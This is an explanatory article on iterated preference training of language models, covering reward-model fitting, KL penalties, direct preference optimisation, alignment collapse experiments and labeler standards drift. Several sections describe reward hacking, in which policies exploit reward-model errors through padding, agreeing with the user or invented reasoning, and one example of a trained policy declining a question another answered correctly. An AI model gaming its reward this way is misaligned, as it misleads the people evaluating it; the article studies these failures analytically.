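# Feedback loops in iterated human feedback training of language models

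## How iterated preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing. This stage produces fluent text, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that the model also tends to reproduce harmful or biased content from its sources. Developers then show people pairs of the model's answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train the model to give more answers like the preferred ones.

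Developers can train a model on human preferences once or in rounds, with people judging the new model's answers after each round. The repeated version, called iterated preference training, is a feedback loop because people's choices shape the model, which then produces the answers they choose between in the next round. The model may also influence people's judgment, if reading thousands of its answers changes their sense of what a good answer is.

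### One round, step by step

Write x for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y | x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Researchers call a model seen this way a policy. Let π₀ be the model before any preference training and πₜ the policy at the start of round t. A round goes like this:

1. The developer draws prompts from a stored set, or has people write them on the spot.
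2. The current policy πₜ generates two responses to each prompt, y₁ and y₂.
3. A labeler picks the better response. (A labeler is anyone whose judgment of model outputs goes into training, whether a paid annotator or an end user.) The choice is a comparison.
4. The developer fits a reward model, usually a second neural network, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. The fit pushes the responses labelers chose above the ones they passed over.
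5. The developer trains the policy to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, typically π₀. The result is πₜ₊₁.

The next round begins when the developer samples responses from πₜ₊₁ and sends them to labelers. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) formally describes this cycle, in which the developer adds the new comparisons to all earlier ones and uses the full set for the next update. The responses that labelers read in the second round therefore depend on what labelers chose in the first.

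Dong and colleagues give the usual reason for asking labelers to compare texts rather than score them, which is that people struggle to score a text accurately on an absolute scale and find it easier to say which of two they prefer.

### From choices to scores

Fitting a reward model takes some account of how choices relate to scores. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a true reward r*(x, y), and that a labeler picks y₁ over y₂ with probability

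P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r*(x, y₁) / (exp r*(x, y₁) + exp r*(x, y₂)) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose y₁ has the higher reward by 0.5. Then e to the power −0.5 is about 0.61, and 1 / 1.61 is 0.62, so labelers choose y₁ 62% of the time. A difference of zero gives 50% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. The developer fits the reward model r by making the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), with y⁺ the response the labeler chose and y⁻ the other one.

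The formula depends only on differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt would not change the predicted choices. Comparisons therefore carry no information about how good the responses are overall. If labelers came to find all of a model's answers mediocre but kept ranking them in the same order and with the same consistency, the data would look the same.

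The model also requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that labelers who favour A over B and B over C must favour A over C. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, object that studies of human decisions contradict this, and that the mismatch is worse when the choices come from a mixed population. They add that reward models fitted this way predict only about 70% of choices correctly. That figure is weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because even a perfect reward model would be right only 62% of the time on a pair whose true rewards differ by 0.5.

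### The penalised objective

In step 5 the developer looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the average runs over prompts and the policy's own responses. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. It is zero when π and π₀ agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that π₀ would rarely give. The number β sets the price of moving.

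The penalty is needed because a reward model learns only from the kind of response labelers have compared, and Ye and colleagues describe it as accurate only locally. If the policy is trained too hard against it, the reward score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving, which is called overoptimisation. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) adds that the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied, where it might otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring ones.

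The best policy under this objective has an exact form,

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) there only to make the probabilities add up to one. It is worth putting numbers in. Take two responses that π₀ gives equally often, with rewards 0.5 apart. At β = 1 the best policy favours the better one by 1.65 to 1, the same 62% as the labelers. At β = 0.1 it favours it by 148 to 1. A mild majority taste among labelers can become a near-certainty in the model, and the next round's labelers will then hardly see the alternative.

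Direct preference optimisation, the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses this formula to do without a separate reward model. Take logarithms, rearrange, and the reward comes out as β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x). Every policy is thus the best policy for some reward, and that reward can be read off the policy's own probabilities. Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses and far too expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between them, it cancels. What is left is a loss in terms of the policy alone:

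−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))).

Minimising this loss raises the probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones, most strongly on pairs where the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected response. Steps 4 and 5 merge into one. The developer can still repeat the loop by sampling new pairs from the trained policy and asking labelers to compare them.

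### How fresh the responses are

Methods differ mainly in how recent the policy that generates the responses is. In offline training, all responses come from models fixed before training starts. Iterated training periodically switches to a newer policy, and fully online training switches after every small batch. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind implemented all three with a nine-billion-parameter model. Their offline version took every response from the initial model. The iterated version changed policy after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, and the online version updated both the reward model and the policy after each batch. After they added a rule for selecting the response pairs with the most uncertain reward model predictions, online training matched the results of offline training on 200,000 comparisons with fewer than 20,000.

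Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the number of training steps between updates of the model that generates the responses. They trained with direct preference optimisation and tested the results on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended instructions on which another language model acts as judge. The starting model had a win rate of 27%, and offline training raised it to 53%. Updating every step gave 83%, but updating every ten steps achieved nearly all of that gain, with a win rate of 82%.

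Neither experiment involved a human labeler. Asghari and colleagues simulated people's choices with a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Lanchantin and colleagues used an openly available reward model. Dong and colleagues did something similar, saying that human feedback costs more than open-source projects can afford. Such a stand-in has a fixed standard, meaning the weights a labeler gives to the qualities of a response and the level at which the labeler calls it good. These results are strong evidence that fresh responses help when the judge never changes, but they cannot show whether human judges do change.

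### Anthropic's weekly updates and Llama 2's batches

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), noted that developers could repeat the comparison and training steps continuously. In practice, most of its comparisons came from models trained only on written demonstrations, and some came from models that had been through reinforcement learning.

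Anthropic ran the loop in earnest that same year. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model that offered two responses at every turn, and the workers continued the conversation with whichever they found more helpful and honest. The team gathered 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from its initial model. Another 52,000 came from a version that generated several candidates, most often 16, and showed the one its reward model scored highest. A last set of 22,000 came from RLHF policies, which the team replaced roughly once a week for about five weeks. At each update it mixed the new comparisons with the old ones and trained new reward models and policies from them. (Anthropic called this "online" training; in the terms used above it is iterated.)

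The team iterated the training because the reward models became less reliable at high scores, where they had few examples to learn from. A policy trained to score highly is a good source of such examples. The team also worried that training narrows the range of a policy's responses, so they kept several versions of the policy available to the workers at once.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models also had about 20% more data and better training settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test of two policies with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the initial model's data, and the other used an even mixture of all three data sets. Crowdworkers preferred the second. The test shows that better responses make better training data, but it does not isolate the effect of the weekly loop, because a third of the mixture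 came from the earlier candidate-picking stage.

The reward model's forecasts were less accurate. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare versions of the policy from different points in training, then converted both the workers' choices and the reward model's scores to the Elo scale used for chess players. The reward model significantly overestimated how much the Elo ratings based on workers' choices would rise. Much of the gap arose because the reward model had scored single replies to stored conversations, whereas the workers held whole conversations with the models. Bai and colleagues attributed the rest to possible intransitivity and to the reward model inaccurately scoring responses from the policy trained against it. The workers' choices also became harder to predict. The final reward model agreed with labelers on 74% of comparisons from the initial model, but on only 67% of those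 from the weekly policies.

Meta used the same cycle at a much larger scale for *Llama 2* (2023). It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches and trained five successive policies, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Meta went back to labelers before each new version because a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade when the policy starts producing responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. RLHF-V3, which learned only from samples of its predecessor, got worse at composing rhyming poems, so Meta brought back the best samples from all earlier versions. As the policies improved, near-ties also made up a growing share of the comparisons, which weakened the labelers' signal because more of it depended on fine distinctions on which people disagree. The helpfulness reward model predicted the labelers' choice 81% of the time on pairs they marked as significantly different,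 but only 55% of the time, barely better than chance, on pairs they marked as negligibly different or unsure.

### Preference data in 2026

According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations still collect their data only once, from fixed policies. Developers that can afford repeated rounds of labeling generally buy them from specialist vendors. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert describes a typical smaller contract as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries for six weeks. Developers discard much of the early data while they and the vendor work out the instructions, and they hope to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week. They want the labeled responses to come from their own recent models, but in practice the responses come from the same model family and seldom from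 the latest version.

Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies knows how much of the latest models' preference data comes from human judgments and how much from AI. Products also collect preferences by showing users two answers side by side or a thumbs-up button, and whether a company trains on these clicks or only uses them for evaluation depends on the product. Anthropic's *model training notice* lists inputs and outputs that users submit as feedback among its training data. For the Claude 4 models, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying it used data-labeling services, paid contractors and users who had opted in. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* that developers use preferences where no right answer exists. For example, someone has to judge which of two explanations is clearer, whereas a program can check a sum.

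### What can change between rounds

The responses, the reward model and the labelers can all change from one round to the next. The responses change because a new policy produced them, which is called response shift. The reward model changes because the developer refits it to a larger pool. A vendor may supply different labelers or revise their instructions, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists expertise, fatigue and interface design among the things that alter human judgments. The same labeler may also come to judge the same responses differently, which is called standards drift.

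Anthropic's project illustrates how hard these are to separate. Its pool of crowdworkers changed over time. When Bai and colleagues had their older models rated again, the gaps between the models were smaller than in an earlier experiment. The researchers thought this was mainly due to a change in how the models generated text, but said that a different mix of workers, or changed expectations among workers who had by then dealt mostly with better models, might also have contributed.

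The procedure does not account for the last possibility. Step 4 pools comparisons from every round and fits one reward to them, as if they all reflected a single r*. If labelers in week five care less about length than labelers did in week one, the fitted reward is a compromise between the two standards, weighted by the number of comparisons from each week, and it may not match anyone's preferences in either week.

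## What the loop does when labelers' standards stay fixed

Iterated training can go wrong even if the people judging the responses never change their standards. Researchers usually study this by replacing the labeler with a frozen reward model, so any remaining problem must come from the training procedure.

### Why old comparisons misjudge new responses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that looks sound on old responses and fails on new ones. The starting policy gives one of three responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature, which is strong in the rare third response. The reward model ranks the two common responses correctly but gives the worst response the highest score.

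Suppose the irrelevant feature is worth 1 in the third response and 0 in the others. The scores are then 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, and the formula for the best policy under the KL penalty gives these results:

| Policy | Share of the worst response | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

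Light training helps because it mostly moves probability from mediocre responses to good ones. Heavy training raises the reward score further but makes the responses worse, a problem called overoptimisation. Direct preference optimisation has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

Fresh comparisons should correct the error. In the example, only 4% of pairs drawn from the starting policy match the worst response with a better one. After heavy training 24% do, so labelers have many more chances to reject it. But if β were smaller still, nearly every pair would consist of the worst response twice, and labelers' choices would carry no information. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a reward model's errors can accumulate, and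 become hard to correct, once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives. Developers who collect comparisons too often waste some of the information in them, but if they wait too long, the policy moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, put a limit on the damage. Let e be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the responses it learned from. When it scores a new policy, its estimate of that policy's average reward can be off by at most C · e, where

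C = √(average over the training data of (new probability / old probability)²).

In the example, C is 1.3 after light training and 6.1 after heavy training. If half of the labeled responses came from the new policy, C could not exceed √2, or about 1.4, because no response could be more than twice as common under the policy as in the data. If all of the labeled responses came from the new policy, C would be 1, though both results hold only until the policy changes again.

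More comparisons of the old responses are no substitute. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a reward model generally cannot represent human judgment exactly. The version that best fits the old policy's responses then differs from the version that best fits the new policy's, and unlimited data of the old kind will only lead to the former. Collecting new comparisons would solve this but is slow and expensive, so they instead reweight the old ones. A comparison of y⁺ with y⁻ gets the weight

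π_new(y⁺) π_new(y⁻) / (π_old(y⁺) π_old(y⁻)),

so that pairs the new policy would be likely to produce count for more. This improved the final policy on a summarisation task and a chatbot task. The full ratio also contains the probability that a labeler prefers y⁺ to y⁻, once on top and once below, and Ackermann and colleagues cancel it. They can do so only if labelers would judge the pair today as they did originally, so the method depends on fixed standards.

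Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, also tried to update the reward model without new labels. They note that reinforcement learning had more than doubled the average length of a model's responses, so the reward model was scoring texts quite unlike those it was trained on. Their method samples ten responses to each instruction, groups them by meaning, and treats responses from the largest group as preferred to the others. Human judges preferred the retrained policy to an older OpenAI model 57.4% of the time, compared with 55.1% for a policy trained the standard way. The gain is small, perhaps because an answer's frequency is a poor predictor of whether people like it.

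### Four rounds with a frozen labeler

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether fresh comparisons correct the reward model. In place of people, it used a "gold" reward model with seven billion parameters from AlpacaFarm, a toolkit for simulating human feedback. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the "proxy" reward models trained on the gold model's choices had 70 million or 160 million. The proxy models were in roughly the same position as an ordinary reward model trained on people's choices, which has to imitate something much more complex than itself.

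In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, the gold model chose between the answers, and the researchers trained a proxy on the choices. They then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps they scored its answers to 2,000 unseen instructions with both the proxy and the gold model. They ran four rounds and repeated nearly every configuration with eight random seeds.

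They set the KL penalty very low, at 0.0001, so the policy could move far from its starting point, and they compared methods by the gold score reached at each distance, measured in nats. At 200 nats, a typical response is about e²⁰⁰ times as probable under the trained policy as under the original one. For a response of the maximum length, 256 tokens (word pieces), that is a little more than a factor of two per token.

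Wolf and colleagues varied three parts of the procedure:

| Design choice | Options | Result by the fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons used to fit the proxy | Newest round only; a fixed-size sample from all rounds; everything so far | Everything so far did best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. The sample did slightly better than the newest round alone |
| Reward used to train the policy | Newest proxy; average or minimum of all proxies' scores; one proxy with averaged weights | Little difference with small proxies. With larger ones, the average and the minimum came close to pooling all comparisons |
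| Policy at the start of a round | The base policy; last round's policy; a blend of earlier policies | The base policy was the most robust |

After the first round, policies that had moved more than about 200 nats from the base model had gold scores below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base model kept positive gold scores at the same distances, whichever comparisons the researchers had used. Pooling all comparisons was already the best option in the second round. With pooling and restarts, the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed each round.

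Pooling helps partly because it provides more data, giving the proxy 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000 by the fourth round. But proxies trained only on the newest 1,000 comparisons also did much better in round four than in round one, so fresh responses help even when the amount of data stays the same. This is a cleaner test of fresh responses than Anthropic's 2022 comparison, which used mixed data.

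For most configurations, the gains shrank after the third round, and every design still had some overoptimisation after the fourth. Average scores also showed only part of the problem. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores and found that they diverged again at large distances in every round, though fastest in the first.

The gains faded even though the labeler was a frozen network with fixed standards. If a company's gains fade after three rounds of human labeling, that alone doesn't show that its labelers have become harder to please.

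### Restarting from the base policy

The most severe failures occurred when each round continued from the previous round's policy. The policy overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover. Its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though each round used new comparisons. A policy that restarted from the base model, with the same sampled comparisons, improved every round. With the blended starting point, scores rose steadily on average, but runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover.

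Simple algebra explains much of the danger. If each round uses the last round's policy as its reference, the best policy in the next round is proportional to πₜ(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β). With the same reward every time, t rounds give

πₜ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(t · r(x, y) / β),

which is the result of a single round with a penalty t times weaker. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 0.1, which favoured the better of two responses by 148 to 1 in the earlier example. Nobody's taste has changed, but one of the responses has almost disappeared. Restarting from the base policy, with the base policy as the reference, stops the factors from multiplying.

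*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves a related result without a reward model. It assumes that preferences are fixed and strongly transitive, meaning that if people usually choose A over B and B over C, they choose A over C at least as often as they make either of those choices. Repeated training can then concentrate the policy until its responses have almost no variety, even if it began by giving every response some probability. This happens faster when training uses the current policy more heavily as the reference, makes larger updates, or takes more of the compared responses from the current policy. The last of these is awkward because correcting a reward model's errors also requires responses from the current policy.

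When the policy is restarted each round, it has to relearn what it achieved in the previous one, and Wolf and colleagues think this limits how far it can eventually improve. They suggest that blending might catch up with restarting over more rounds, particularly with larger reward models, which tend to be overoptimised less, but they did not run enough rounds to test this.

The optimiser may also cause some collapses. Asghari and colleagues also used a fixed simulated labeler, and found that earlier online methods improved for a number of batches and then deteriorated sharply. Lowering the learning rate delayed the drop but gave worse results. Adding a small constant, ε, to the training signal solved the problem. Without the constant, the signal for a response is the reward model's probability that it beats the other response in its pair, minus one half, so the two signals sum to zero. With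 the constant, they sum to 2ε, and training slightly raises the probability of sampled responses on average. Such a small change would hardly have helped if the labeler had caused the deterioration.

### The steering term

Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) are more pessimistic about retraining. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, they argue that ordinary iterated training leaves out part of the policy's effect on its own future reward, and that this omission can make the reward model's errors persist or get worse.

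Let θ be the parameters of the policy and φ those of the reward model. Write J(θ, φ) for the penalised objective, meaning the average score minus the KL penalty, and L(θ, φ) for the reward model's loss on labeled responses from the policy. If the developer refits the reward model fully each time, its parameters are a function of the policy's:

φ*(θ) = the φ that minimises L(θ, φ).

What the policy earns in the long run is therefore F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ)). The policy parameters appear in this expression twice, once directly and once through the reward model, so the chain rule gives two terms:

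dF/dθ = ∂J/∂θ + (∂J/∂φ) · (dφ*/dθ).

The term ∂J/∂θ is the usual policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The other term, the steering term, measures how a change in the policy alters the responses labelers see, and how those responses alter the next reward model and therefore its scores.

To calculate it, Gauthier and colleagues use the fact that the slope of the loss is zero at its minimum, so ∂L/∂φ = 0 at φ*(θ). This has to stay true as θ changes. Differentiating it gives

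L_φφ · (dφ*/dθ) + L_φθ = 0, and so dφ*/dθ = −L_φφ⁻¹ · L_φθ.

L_φφ is the curvature of the loss, which measures how tightly the data constrain the reward model. L_φθ measures how strongly a change in the policy's responses pushes the reward model to change. Loosely, the reward model changes by L_φθ divided by L_φφ.

The same quantity can be written as a bonus or a penalty on each response. The policy's effective reward is

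r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩,

where I(x, y) is the change in φ from giving the response slightly more weight in the reward model's training data, and g is the direction in which a change in φ raises the policy's average score. The bonus is positive if labels on this response would lead the next reward model to score the policy more highly, and negative if they would lead it to score the policy lower.

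### A reward model that cannot correct itself

A one-dimensional case shows what happens without the steering term. Suppose a response is just a length y, in pages, and its true utility to labelers is U(y) = 10 · exp(−(y − 2)²), so that two pages is ideal. Labelers report U(y) directly. The reward model can only represent scores of the form w · y, and a cost of βy²/2, with β = 0.2, takes the place of the KL penalty. After labelers have scored responses of length y, the best fit is w = U(y)/y. The gradient then splits as follows:

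- The usual term is U(y)/y − βy.
- The steering term is U′(y) − U(y)/y.
- Their sum is U′(y) − βy.

The steering term replaces the reward model's slope with the true slope. With the full gradient, the policy's response length settles at just under two pages, where the utility is almost 10. With the usual term alone, responses keep getting longer until U(y) = βy², at about 3.25 pages, where the utility is 2.1.

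At 3.25 pages, the reward model scores the policy's responses exactly right. New labels match its scores, so retraining changes nothing. But the model still gives longer responses higher scores, while labelers would prefer shorter ones. Gauthier and colleagues prove a many-dimensional version of this result for linear reward models. Under certain conditions on the learning rate and the starting point, the policy moves only along the line set by the reward model's initial weights, and it overshoots the best point on that line.

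When labelers give numerical scores, there is reason to expect that a policy trained to anticipate the next reward model will not learn to corrupt it. If the reward model includes an adjustable constant, the errors of a least-squares fit average out to zero over the policy's own responses. The average score after retraining then equals the average true utility, so the policy gains nothing from misleading the reward model. This argument does not apply to comparisons, because they leave the overall level of the scores undetermined. Gauthier and colleagues do extend the formula for the steering term to comparisons, with one response in each pair coming from a fixed reference policy. They hold labelers' preferences constant throughout, so the steering term covers the policy's effect on the reward model but not on the labelers.

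They call the failure of ordinary training "alignment collapse" and describe it in two different ways. In their main account, the policy moves towards responses the reward model overrates, and retraining on those responses reinforces the errors. In an informal account in the appendix, retraining does correct the overrated responses, but too late, because by then the policy has moved to other responses that the reward model scores inaccurately. The page-length example shows a third possibility, in which the reward model stops changing because its remaining errors are on responses nobody is labeling.

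### Foresighted policy optimisation

The proposed remedy, foresighted policy optimisation, adds the steering term back to the policy's objective, multiplied by a strength γ. The exact term requires inverting L_φφ, a matrix with a row and column for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for a large network. Gauthier and colleagues simplify it in two main ways. They replace the curvature with the identity matrix, and they consider only how a response's label would change that response's own score. With numerical scores, the correction becomes

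−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∂r/∂φ‖².

An overrated response gets a penalty and an underrated one a bonus, and both are larger where the reward model's score changes easily.

This "relaxed" version needs the true utility U, which a developer does not have. A "lookahead" version uses the reward model's last update to estimate the error. If retraining has just lowered a response's score, the response was probably overrated, so the method penalizes it by a constant times the drop.

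The researchers first tested the relaxed version on problems where a formula gave the true utility. In one, the policy chose a point in ten dimensions, and the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Ordinary iterated training moved towards the best point at first and then drifted away. Foresighted training reached the best point, and the difference held over five random seeds. But the comparison favors foresighted training, because its policy received a correction computed from the true utility, while the ordinary policy had only the reward model.

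Their further experiments with ordinary training are more informative about when collapse happens. Enlarging the reward model's layers from 32 units to 256 largely removed it. Keeping every labeled response since the start, instead of only the most recent 50 as in the original setup, also largely removed it. Keeping the last 500 responses did not reliably help.

The team then trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, for 500 steps. At each step the policy generated eight short candidate responses, and the method picked one to train on. Ordinary training picked the candidate with the highest score, while the foresighted versions added their correction before choosing. The labeler was a frozen copy of the original Llama model, which selected whichever response it assigned the higher probability per token. This standard is stable but strange, because it rewards the policy for writing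 as the original model would.

Afterwards, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions:

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed version against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead version against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
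| Relaxed version against lookahead version | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The relaxed version had the larger advantage, but unlike ordinary training, it consulted the labeler about all eight candidates at every step, so some of its gain may come from that extra information. Some may also come from caution, since the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods. In the published examples, the relaxed version sometimes declines to answer a question that the ordinary policy answers correctly, such as which common vaccines permanently alter DNA (none do).

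The lookahead version is the fairer test because it chose among candidates without the labeler's help. In 93% of cases, its estimates agreed with the labeler about whether the reward model was overconfident. But 54.6% is a small advantage (one-sided p = 0.03), and it comes from one training run per method. The comparison also leaves out the model before training, so it cannot show that ordinary training made Llama worse, and the evidence for collapse comes from the small problems.

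Other recent methods keep the policy's objective unchanged and adjust the reward during training. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) updates the reward model at every step by scoring a group of the policy's new responses, discarding the ambiguous ones, and training the reward model to separate the high scorers from the low scorers. This keeps the reward model up to date with the policy's responses, but the new labels come from its own scores, so a response it badly overrates would be labeled good. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a separate language model reads the responses that training is reinforcing and describes any tricks it finds. A judge then checks later responses for those tricks and lowers their reward. This brings in outside information, but only about problems that the separate model can recognise.

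### When retraining corrects errors and when it entrenches them

Wolf and colleagues found that retraining made the reward model more accurate, and Gauthier and colleagues found that it could leave the policy stuck or drifting. Their setups differ in almost every respect that matters:

| | Wolf and colleagues | Gauthier and colleagues, small network | Gauthier and colleagues, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
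| Reward model | 70 or 160 million parameters, refitted each round | Two layers of 32 units, updated continuously | A pretrained network, with only the final layer adjustable |
| Source of true quality | Seven-billion-parameter reward model | A formula | Frozen copy of the original policy |
| Feedback | Comparisons | Numerical scores | Comparisons |
| Data for each update | All rounds so far, in the best setup | Last 50 responses | Newest pairs |
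| Policy at each round | Restarts from the base, in the best setup | Continues | Continues |
| Rounds | 4 | 4,000 | 500 |

The results conflict less than the abstracts suggest. Both teams found that keeping all the old data helps a great deal and that larger reward models do better. Wolf and colleagues also produced something close to alignment collapse when they trained each policy starting from the previous one. Gauthier and colleagues nearly eliminated the collapse by giving the reward model more capacity or all the old data. The teams disagree mostly about which setup resembles real training. Anthropic's 2022 project pooled old and new comparisons and restarted the policy from the base model, so in those two respects it was closer to Wolf and colleagues' best setup.

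Capacity matters because a reward model can only correct errors it can represent. In the page-length example, the reward model had one adjustable number. Suppose it also had a constant, and the policy varied its lengths a little around 3.25 pages. Labelers would prefer the shorter responses, so retraining would turn the fitted slope negative and the policy would move back towards two pages. The original reward model could not make this correction, however many labels it was trained on. But a reward model can be much smaller than the labeler without causing a collapse. Wolf and colleagues' proxies were about 40 to 100 times smaller than the gold model and still improved with retraining. The overoptimisation that remained after four rounds may reflect their limited size, or just the small number of comparisons.

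Data from earlier rounds matter most when the reward model has limited capacity. Such a model fits the responses it is trained on and gets worse at judging others. If it is trained only on the newest responses, it can lose what it had learned about better ones that the policy no longer produces. Variety within a round also matters, because labelers can show that an alternative is better only if they see it.

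The convexity assumption matters less. To derive the steering term, Gauthier and colleagues assume that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, roughly bowl-shaped, so that it has a single minimum and φ*(θ) is well defined. In their small network, this assumption failed at all 81 points they checked. Their simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the exact formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96. So the formula for the steering term is not strictly valid for neural networks, but it may still be a useful guide. Wolf and colleagues' measurements do not depend on convexity.

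On this evidence, retraining should correct errors when the reward model is large enough to distinguish good responses from those that exploit its errors, the developer keeps old comparisons, and the policy still produces meaningfully different responses. Retraining is likely to entrench errors when a small reward model learns only from the latest output of a policy that is never restarted. Nobody has run the experiment needed to settle this, which would vary reward model size, retention of old comparisons, and policy restarts together on a large language model over many rounds.

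All of these studies also define quality as whatever the simulated labeler prefers. Human labelers, however, can hold a fixed standard that is wrong. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists padding, agreeing with the user and invented reasoning among the ways policies raise their scores without improving. If labelers consistently fail to notice when a well-written argument is false, they will fail to notice it in the fresh comparisons too. A larger reward model would then learn their mistake more accurately, and the steering term would not help, because it corrects the reward model only towards what labelers choose.

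## What counts as a change in labelers' standards

A frozen reward model gives the same response the same score in every round, but people may judge it differently from one round to the next. Lambert says that preferences drift during and after labeling. To measure this drift, researchers have to separate it from other causes of label changes between rounds, including a policy that has become better at fooling people.

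Standards drift can change either the weights a labeler gives to a response's qualities or the bar, the level at which the labeler calls a response good. In both cases, the same person, shown the same responses under the same conditions, would now judge them differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses "annotator drift" more broadly, for any change in labels over time, and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch it. For the unusual outputs that a trained policy produces, the textbook recommends collecting new data, so a developer who mistakes one problem for the other may apply the wrong remedy.

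### Weights and the bar

Suppose labelers care about accuracy and polish, and a response's score is

score = (weight on accuracy × accuracy) + (weight on polish × polish).

Response A has accuracy 2 and polish 1. Response B has accuracy 1 and polish 3. With weights of 1 on accuracy and 0.25 on polish, A scores 2.25 and B scores 1.75. The gap is 0.5, so under the Bradley-Terry model labelers choose A 62% of the time. If the weight on polish rises to 0.75, A scores 2.75 and B scores 3.25, and labelers choose A only 38% of the time.

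The bar matters when labelers judge a response by itself, for instance with a thumbs-up button. Take the probability of a thumbs-up to be σ(score − bar), with σ the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model:

| Weights on accuracy and polish | Bar | A chosen over B | Thumbs-up for A | Thumbs-up for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.25 | 1 | 62% | 78% | 68% |
| 1 and 0.25 | 2 | 62% | 56% | 44% |
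| 1 and 0.75 | 1 | 38% | 85% | 90% |

Raising the bar from 1 to 2 cuts A's thumbs-up rate from 78% to 56% but doesn't affect the comparison, because the bar shifts both scores equally and cancels out. A uniform rise in expectations is therefore undetectable from comparisons. This is true even when new responses are paired with old ones, because the labeler holds both to the new bar. A bar that rises on only some prompts is also undetectable, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt.

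A rising bar doesn't harm training, because the best policy also depends only on differences between scores. But people could become steadily less satisfied with a model without its developer being able to tell from the comparisons. According to Lambert, almost everyone trains on pairwise rankings and keeps ratings of single responses as supplementary data. A rising bar would show up in those ratings.

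### Labels that change while standards stay the same

A change in the responses being compared can look like a change in labelers' weights. With a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0.25 on polish, the more polished of A and B wins 38% of comparisons. Suppose training then makes every response accurate, so that labelers compare two responses with accuracy 2, one with polish 1 and the other with polish 3. The more polished one now wins 62%. A developer who tracked how often the more polished response wins would see the same rise that came from tripling the weight on polish, even though labelers' weights had not changed.

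Staff changes have a similar effect, even if no labeler changes their mind. If the labelers on a team give polish a weight of 0.25 and the vendor replaces half of them with people who give it 0.75, A's share of choices falls from 62% to 50%.

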